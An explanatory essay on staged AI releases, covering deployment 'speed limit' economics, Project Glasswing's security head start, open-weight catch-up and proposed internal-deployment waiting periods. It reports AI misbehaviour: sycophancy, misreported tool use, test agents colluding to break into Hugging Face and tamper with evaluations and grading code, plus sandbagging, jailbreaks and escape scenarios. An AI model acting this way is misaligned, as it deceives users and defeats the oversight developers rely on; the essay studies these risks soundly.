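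To set a tax, a regulator would need to know more about the company than it would to forbid first-year use. Suppose the company in the opening example bears half the losses, 30 a year instead of 60. Launching at once is then worth 2 × (9 − 3) = 12 to the company, and waiting to learn the truth is worth 9. It launches, although society would do better if it waited. A tax of just over 3 on first-year use would make it wait. But if the company bears only a sixth of the losses, launching is worth 16, and the tax has to exceed 7. A regulator that doesn't know what share of the losses the company bears can forbid use in year one. A tax high enough to make any company wait would have the same effect.

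The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other policy would do at least as well with every possible company and better with some. If the technology has a finite number of levels, then

φ is time-consistent and has the best worst case ⇒ φ = φ̄

apart from payments that don't affect anyone's choices. A cap with a bonus for reaching it, for instance, can offer the same guarantee at the start. But the regulator would later want to drop the bonus, because it discourages companies from stopping early when they learn something worrying. The temporary taxes on automation in the adjustment models depend on a government keeping its promises, so a policy that a government would have no reason to abandon is attractive.

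Restraint is valuable in this model because deployment is irreversible. If a company could scale back as soon as harm appeared, there would be much less reason to keep its deployment below the level that looks best today.

The worst case covers only companies, so the regulator still has to estimate how likely the technology is to be bad and average over good and bad outcomes. The speed limit therefore won't protect society if that estimate is poor. The theorems also assume that a company loses something when society does. They don't cover a company that profits from the harm, or one that holds back a useful product to protect sales of an older one.

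The cap rises in steps only if the regulator keeps learning or, in an extension of the model, if people use the time to make the technology safer. If the regulator in the opening example expects to learn nothing, its best choice is to set the "speed limit" at full scale from the first day, which is worth 6. If the average year looked bad instead, the cap would stay at zero, which is a ban. Koh and Sanguanmoo similarly found in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper on learning by doing alone, that the boundary of a sandbox should move only when the regulator's beliefs change.

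Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where a limit for AI should be. They think the 2023 call for a pause "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal.

### What laboratories find and miss

AI developers can find common kinds of misbehaviour before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last reply from real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a newer model write a replacement. They counted how often the new replies contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. For disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for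 OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

It was worse at predicting exact rates. Across all 20 kinds, it did no better overall than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool to do sums and presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2.

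The method is a form of lab learning, but it depends on earlier learning by doing, because the replayed conversations come from older models that OpenAI had already released. It is therefore less reliable for uses that only a new model makes possible. However, realistic conversations do help with another weakness of lab tests, which is that models can recognise them. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified almost all traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1 percent of replayed conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones.

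Rare failures are harder to find. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Red-teamers, who try to make a model fail, can uncover rarer problems, but they can't easily tell how often these would arise in normal use.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolated from a small sample of requests. A request that draws a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts will probably look safe if it is tried only once, so they estimated each request's probability of drawing a dangerous answer. They then measured how the highest probabilities rose as the sample grew, and extended the trend. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts assume that later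 users make the same kinds of requests as those in the sample, which a determined attacker wouldn't do.

A limited release can reveal failures that are too rare to show up reliably in laboratory tests. Suppose a model fails once in ten million messages. A test with a million messages has about a 10 percent chance of catching the failure. A service that handles a billion messages a day would produce about 100 failures daily, and a release to 1 percent of its users would produce about one a day. Deployed models already handle billions of queries daily, according to Jones and colleagues, so even a small pilot can be a very large sample. Gans assumes that a pilot's chance of finding harm is no greater than its share of full use. This is therefore too pessimistic for many AI failures, provided that someone notices them.

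In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Tests before release missed the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users in comparison trials liked it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from this pilot because people enjoyed the behaviour that could harm them. A longer trial that measured only whether users were pleased would probably have been no better.

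Some harms take time as well as scale to appear. Gans gives the example of generative AI in education, which might first demotivate students by making assessment harder and later help them through personalised teaching. A short trial would catch only the early effect. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but change people's behaviour later. Letting a few school districts use AI for several years would reveal more than a laboratory test or a rapid national rollout followed by a quick review. But every district or country would rather let another go first and learn from its mistakes, so there may be too few volunteers.

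### Which releases can be withdrawn

OpenAI started rolling back its GPT-4o update on 28 April 2025, three days after releasing it (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). This was close to the reversible case in the opening example, and the service had 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). A developer can roll back a model that runs on its own computers. But the rollback couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice. Gans's model counts such harm in the first year's losses, which is adequate for bad advice but not for a stolen database or an engineered pathogen, whose effects continue after the developer withdraws the model.

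Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. *Beyond the binary*, a report on such models by the European think tank CFG, points out that users can also modify their copies to get around the safeguards. A developer can still learn by doing before it publishes the weights if it first offers the model as a service on its own computers.

Open-weight models also limit how much a developer can undo by withdrawing a closed model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If a developer withdraws a closed model because its abilities are dangerous, people may be able to download something similar within a year, so the withdrawal mainly gives others time to prepare. Withdrawal does more against a flaw like flattery, because the next developer doesn't have to reproduce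 it.

Dependence can also make a release permanent, even if the developer could switch the model off. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to remove language models once they rely on them, even if the models turned out to harm learning. A company that has dismissed its translators can't quickly return to translating by hand. This reliance takes time to develop, so a fast release of a closed model is easiest to reverse in its first weeks. That favours watching closely for harms from the start and letting schools or hospitals give up their old methods more slowly.

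Delaying deployment isn't always safe either. All three models assume that a technology does no harm until someone adopts it, but the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 did damage before any release. Even in the laboratory, a developer learns about such agents partly by risking the harm they can do.

Regulators learn less than developers from any of these methods. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not trigger the same failures as current ones. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, a regulator with poor data would hold back a safe model for too long or let a dangerous one through. Giving regulators recent, anonymised conversations could correct both errors without delaying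 anyone, though users might object to a government agency reading them.

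## How AI companies stage their releases, and what the delay has bought

In a staged release, a few users try a new model first, while the developer learns how it fails and everyone else prepares for its wide release. In cybersecurity, software makers prepare by using the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers have a model as good. This head start for defenders was the main benefit AI companies expected from restricting their strongest hacking models in 2026. It is also the easiest benefit to check, because people can count flaws and fixes.

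### Testers, partners and the public

The developer's own staff test a model first. For Claude Mythos 5.1, which is strong in biology and hacking, the tests included an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

Outsiders then try to get past the safeguards. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request. Nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours of trying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The company thought ruling out every jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could catch people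 before they used them at scale.

A developer may give a model with dangerous abilities to vetted partners before releasing it to the public. The general release then comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a question about hacking or biology, a weaker model answers it. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Trusted access continues after general release and gives vetted users the same model with some safeguards switched off.

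Some steps have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic wasn't sure it had enough computers to meet demand for Fable 5, so it included it in its subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra for it after that.

A developer can also reverse a release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Or it can change what a model is allowed to do without changing who has access. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in software, which Fable 5 mostly left to the weaker model, but it still can't write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic expected the new rules to interrupt programmers about 60 percent less often.

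### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. By late August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had published their own copy of the full model, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

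In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had no way to tell whether the nine months of staged release had prevented misuse or the model had never been very dangerous.

Anyone could download GPT-2, so OpenAI couldn't have taken back any of the four versions. It kept GPT-3, released in 2020, on its own computers and admitted people from a waiting list until November 2021. OpenAI then tested GPT-4 for about seven months, from August 2022 to March 2023. More than 50 outside experts tried to get dangerous answers out of it, and OpenAI trained it to refuse more of their requests. By the company's measure, the released model was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. But Microsoft had already put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before the official release, and had to limit the length of conversations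 after the chatbot insulted and threatened users.

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. The company releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so that people can adjust and OpenAI can learn from real use what its tests missed. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that this was safer than building a very powerful system in private and having only one chance to release it well.

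That is a good argument for small steps, but not necessarily for slow ones. A company could follow it by releasing a slightly better model every month, and people might still have less time to adapt than if it released a much better one every two years. Iterative deployment also suits some dangers better than others. A company can notice and correct a model that flatters its users, but if a model lets people break into hospital computer systems, the first release may do harm before the company can fix it.

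### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and announced no date for a wider release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for a model that wasn't on general sale.

The launch partners in this scheme, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse the code of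 such software, and volunteers often maintain it.

Anthropic reasoned that others would soon build models just as good at hacking. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, it expected many companies to have such a model within 6 to 12 months and feared that some would release theirs without safeguards. That day it also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including power, water and health care providers. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

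By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the scheme. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. In April it fixed 423 security bugs in total, about as many as in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla's engineers credit both the model and their own better techniques for steering AI models, running many at once and filtering out false alarms (Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

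Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers. The May counts in the table come from the update and from a copy of the company's public dashboard in a post by Openwall (2026), a security project. The November counts come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
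|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if no new reports came in.

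The real backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to scan for the fix. About 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist. Maintainers also decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. The figures for the two dates aren't perfectly comparable either. The November figures include flaws found by newer Claude models, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had just removed many duplicates. But these factors are unlikely to account for the whole seven-to-one gap.

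People are the bottleneck at each stage. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94 percent as real, but only 1,862 of those had reached a maintainer, partly because nobody had the capacity to report the rest. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. Maintainers seem to have started with the worst flaws, since by then they had patched about 14 percent of the high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, compared with 6 percent of all reported flaws.

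Companies repairing their own code were much faster, even with a weaker model. Customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, using it with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through the disclosure programme by November. Early access to the best model mattered less here than having staff who could change the code without anyone's permission.

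Anthropic made the general release conditional on its own safeguards being strong enough to stop misuse, not on any of these repairs. How long the head start lasted therefore depended on how quickly Anthropic could build filters, and it could have ended with every open-source flaw still unpatched.

### Thousands of defenders at OpenAI

OpenAI shared its models for security work more widely. In February 2026 it had introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals verify their identity online and companies apply on behalf of their teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI could restrict their access where it had little information about who was using the model and why, for example when they used it through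 another company's platform. CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program with new GPT 5.4 Cyber* reported that OpenAI intended the programme for "thousands of individuals and organizations".

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.5, to the public in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). According to Pulse 2.0, a business news site, most defenders were to keep using GPT-5.5 through trusted access, and a smaller group would get the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as simulated attacks.

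GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, and its release caused no catastrophe, which some people took as proof that Anthropic had been too cautious. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found that this comparison was partly flawed because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and some of the tests were too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. On that scale, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

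OpenAI's approach reaches more of the people who need to make repairs, but each extra account is another that a criminal could steal or obtain by lying. Anthropic accepted that 200 organisations were too few, and estimated in its June announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

### One model under two names

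On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has the classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it at first. The split lets the public use the model's other abilities, for work such as drug design or accounting, without waiting for a solution to the hacking problem.

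A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for such a release. It may have finished them that week, after testing new cybersecurity safeguards on the weaker Opus 4.7 in the spring. But the two announcements also set different standards. On 2 June the company wanted safeguards that would stop attackers without blocking defenders, but on 9 June it accepted strong safeguards that it admitted would also block harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry.

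That imprecision has hindered defenders. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July, safeguards kept leading American models from helping with the investigation. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Applying for trusted access takes too long for a victim that needs help within hours.

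At the June launch, Anthropic had no clear timeline for giving more vetted users access to Mythos, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. A US export-control order then took both models offline for a time. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for the next versions through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

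General release also creates a risk of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of ordinary requests and trains its own model on the answers. The copy might have some of the original's abilities and none of its safeguards. Filters on hacking questions don't address this risk. Anthropic added a classifier for distillation to Fable 5 and later closed off a common method that used edited conversations. If these measures fail, releasing the safe version helps shorten the head start that restricting the other version was meant to protect.

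### Repairs against the spread of the same ability

The head start ends when attackers can get a similar model without safeguards, most likely an open-weight one. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were already so close to Mythos that restricting it no longer mattered much.

Tests have put the gap at four to ten months. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and just under seven months behind on simulated attacks against a whole network. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found in its own tests that GLM-5.2's hacking skills matched those of a closed model from four months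 earlier.

Across abilities in general, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private results are probably more accurate, because developers can train their models on material that resembles a public test.

GLM-5.3 shows how widely the estimates for a single model can differ. When Z.ai announced the model in August, it reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on one public hacking test and came just behind the best American models on another. Epoch AI considers the first test nearly useless for telling top models apart, because they all score close to the maximum. On Epoch AI's combined scale, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*), which would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

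Another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, was also well behind. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models succeeded in about 20. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but the result suggests that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly protected business by itself once someone gave it initial access.

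So Uren's conclusion was premature for writing exploits, the most demanding part of Mythos Preview's work. Six months after the model's launch, its head start there had apparently not ended. If open-weight developers can reproduce Anthropic's jump as quickly as they have matched earlier models, the head start would end in October or November 2026. If they instead stay six to seven months behind the old trend, which Mythos Preview beat by about seven months, it would last until May or June 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump.

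Whether that is long enough depends on the full time between finding a flaw and getting the fix onto people's machines. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a head start of L days, and each takes R days to find its way to users as an installed fix. Those found in the last R days come too late, so the share that defenders close in time is

1 − R / L

as long as R is shorter than L. Under the industry's usual rules, a finder keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. A flaw patched just before the 90-day deadline would therefore take up to 135 days if users needed the full 45 to install the update.

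| Time from discovery to installed fix | Four-month head start | Seven-month head start | Thirteen-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| 90 days | 25% | 57% | 77% |
| 135 days | None | 36% | 65% |

Mozilla probably belongs near the top row, because it writes its own fixes and releases new versions often. Much open-source software is below the bottom row. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched. By November, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the 5,087 reported flaws. If two weeks were typical, they would have patched most of them.

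Defenders can do better than these percentages by doing most of their searching early, as the Glasswing partners seem to have done. They can't do much about the last step, when users have to install the update. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw, according to Axios' report on the June launch. In October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but hadn't yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

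This makes fast patching riskier than it looks. Each published fix shows attackers where a flaw was, and an open-weight model can then help them exploit it, even if the model could never have found the flaw itself. A project that fixes 400 flaws in a month but takes weeks to deliver the fixes could leave its users worse off in the meantime. Software makers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, as well as the time it takes to write one.

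Z.ai tried a much shorter head start, withholding GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model and the company strengthened its controls. Two weeks might be enough to fix an urgent flaw in a service that one company runs, but few volunteer projects could find and confirm a flaw, patch it and distribute the fix in that time. The delay may have let Z.ai's partners repair some of their own systems, and it gave everyone else two weeks' warning.

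### Who got the head start

Anthropic chose partners whose software reaches the most people, so a fix at Apple or in Linux protects millions of users who never had access to the model. A small company that writes its own booking system or payroll software gains much less, because partners such as Apple won't look for flaws in it. Location mattered too. All the named launch partners were American, apart from foundations and companies with members or offices elsewhere, and Mythos 5.1 at first went only to organisations in the United States. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners.

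Supporters of open-weight models see them as the remedy because any hospital or small firm can download one to check its own systems. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replied that attackers would benefit first, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Glasswing figures support the critic on this point. Even defenders with the best model available found flaws much faster than they could repair them, and a hospital that downloads a weaker model will probably have the same problem, with fewer engineers to make the repairs.

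Secrecy was also imperfect. Details of Mythos Preview leaked in March, before Anthropic announced it, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Wired. A leak of details about a model does far less damage than a leak of its weights, which would end the head start at once. But rivals and attackers still learn what is now possible.

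### Was the restriction marketing?

Calling a product too dangerous to sell is a good way to advertise it. In his blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

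Early outside counts gave this some support. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, searched the standard public catalogue and found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly to Glasswing. VulnCheck later noted that Anthropic's public list of fixed flaws had stayed at 27 for nearly three weeks after its launch.

Anthropic says that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so it has to withhold the evidence for months. In the meantime, it publishes a kind of digital fingerprint of each secret report. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint, which shows that Anthropic didn't make up the finding later. By November, the flaws in its records had received a total of 733 public catalogue numbers and security advisories, though one flaw can have both.

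Schneier had a reasonable case for doubting that Mythos Preview was really better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million of Anthropic's credits available. The security start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview on code that other AI tools had already reviewed, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

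The case is much weaker for writing exploits, where Epoch AI found a clear jump. That ability also gave Anthropic the most reason to keep the model from the public, since an attacker needs an exploit, while a defender can often fix a flaw without one. The restriction may well have been both good publicity and a sensible precaution. A developer writing on jyn.dev about the threat from GLM-5.3 thought that Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar project, had "done a lot of good", but was uneasy that both companies later sold them as products.

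### What nobody has measured

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if somebody would otherwise have found the flaw and used it against an important system. Anthropic counts the flaws it reports and the patches that follow, but no AI company has measured how much harm a staged release prevented. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 doesn't show whether staging reduced harm, for the same reason that the lack of misuse after GPT-2 didn't.

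Project Glasswing is hard to evaluate partly because it gave partners several things at once: access to a restricted model, free use of it, shared tools and a reason to treat security as urgent. Some of the repairs would probably have happened even if Anthropic had released the model to everyone and still paid for the defensive work. Others might have happened with an older public model and the same money. To measure the effect of the delay alone, someone would have to keep the money and help the same and change only when outsiders got access.

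When Anthropic added 150 organisations in June, it could have randomly chosen half to get the model first, then compared break-ins between the two groups over the following months. This would have tested how much early access helps a defender, but not how much it helps to keep everyone else out. Serious break-ins are also rare enough that 75 organisations in each group might not have shown a difference.

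The rate at which two parties find the same flaw would be easier to measure. If outsiders independently report a large share of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, attackers were probably close to finding them too, and fixing them early was worth a lot. If almost nobody else finds them, many would have stayed harmless for years, and publishing the patches may have drawn attention to them. Anthropic already records when someone else reported a flaw first, so it could publish that share each month without revealing unpatched flaws.

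## Delays before companies use their own new models

A staged release controls when outsiders get a model, but the developer's own staff usually have it much earlier. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*. Project Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview six weeks later, and the public got Claude Fable 5 nine weeks after that.

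Those fifteen weeks kept the model away from criminals. They did much less about misalignment, because the company was already using the model internally, where a misaligned model could do unusual damage. There, a model may have access to the code that trains its successor or the tests that decide whether it is safe, access it would rarely get from customers. In January 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that internal use alone could pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model could, because someone might steal it.

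### Harm before any release

OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any customer's involvement. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend a total of six days on its premises to find out how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they worked together towards goals that none could have reached alone. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

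On 19 July, five agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). They built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, changed the settings of evaluations and retrieved private grading code. Developers rely on such evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, so an agent that can alter them can undermine that decision.

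Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. By November, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release the strongest of these models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

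Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from renting the models, but the models would still write code and run experiments inside the companies that had trouble controlling them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

*Beware delaying public deployment* adds an argument about companies using each model to help build a more capable one. If a misaligned model does most of the research, it may pass its aims on to its successor. Tests before public release then have to catch the successor, which may be good enough at deception to look safe, or at persuasion to win over the people deciding on its release. It might also escape, and commercial pressure to release something so useful would be strong. A check on internal use comes earlier, when the model is weaker and people still do more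 of the research.

This argument matters most once AI does research with little supervision. In November 2026, Amodei said that models couldn't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might soon be able to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Earlier that month, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

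The difference in capability between the models a company uses and the ones it sells is often called the internal-public gap. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates this gap for Anthropic from a chart in METR's study. Between late February and late September 2026, the best model that most Anthropic employees could use averaged about 5 points ahead of the best public one on the study's capability index. Counting the period when Fable was offline raises the average to 5.4. Outsiders were therefore judging the company's risks from weaker models than its staff were using.

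### Five rules for the interval

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period that begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it won't use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it immediately (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period for all frontier developers, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

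Three weeks earlier, Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) had proposed a stricter rule with a shorter initial wait. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Under Wang's rule, the developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact parameters) of each checkpoint it wanted to use. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models, such as those involving memory, very long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to find.

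The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag is much longer than any of these. Brinton's rule would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development, so the delay has no fixed length.

| Rule | What starts the clock | What the company may not do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | The end of training | Use the model to make later models more capable | Anthropic, unless it asks its outside evaluators to |
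| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | The end of training | The same, for models with significantly greater capabilities | An agency sets the length, and outside evaluators could check compliance |
| Wang's 10 to 90 days | Filing the fingerprint with an auditor | Use the model for anything but safety testing | The auditor |
| AI Futures Project's nine months | The end of training | Use the model for AI research, perhaps with exceptions for safety | Auditors who review what the model is doing |
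| Brinton's rule | Nothing, as the restriction ends on public release | Use the model for internal research and development | Anyone can see the release, but only an insider can see which model researchers use |

The end of training is a poor starting point for the wait because companies can keep adjusting a model for months. A developer could declare a model finished early, wait out the delay, and then add abilities through small updates. Or it could use a half-trained checkpoint for research and argue that the wait hadn't begun. Fingerprinting the model's parameters makes both harder, because changing the parameters changes the fingerprint, and the new version needs its own wait. Wang would still let a developer continue training while it tests a saved copy. A ban on training during the wait would encourage companies to save fewer copies for testing. It would also let research ideas accumulate,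 which could make the next model improve in one jump.

Companies could also dispute whether a model is new enough to count. If a rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities than the previous one, a company could give its own staff a series of improvements that are each too small to trigger a wait. Wang would compare each new checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements eventually add up to trigger a new one. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Developers could still train a model to do badly on the relevant tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should reveal the hidden ability, and by using other AI systems to search the company's research for signs of it.

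The hardest part of enforcing these rules may be telling AI research from other work. Someone who uses a new model to find out why agents ignore instructions is doing safety research, but the answer could also make the next model more useful. Anthropic's rule therefore depends heavily on the researcher's stated purpose. Auditors applying the nine-month lag would face the same problem, and the AI Futures Project would drop the exceptions for safety if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Wang's rule is simpler to check because it bans nearly all use. The developer could still disguise research as testing, for instance by testing the model's skills on real problems from the company's research.

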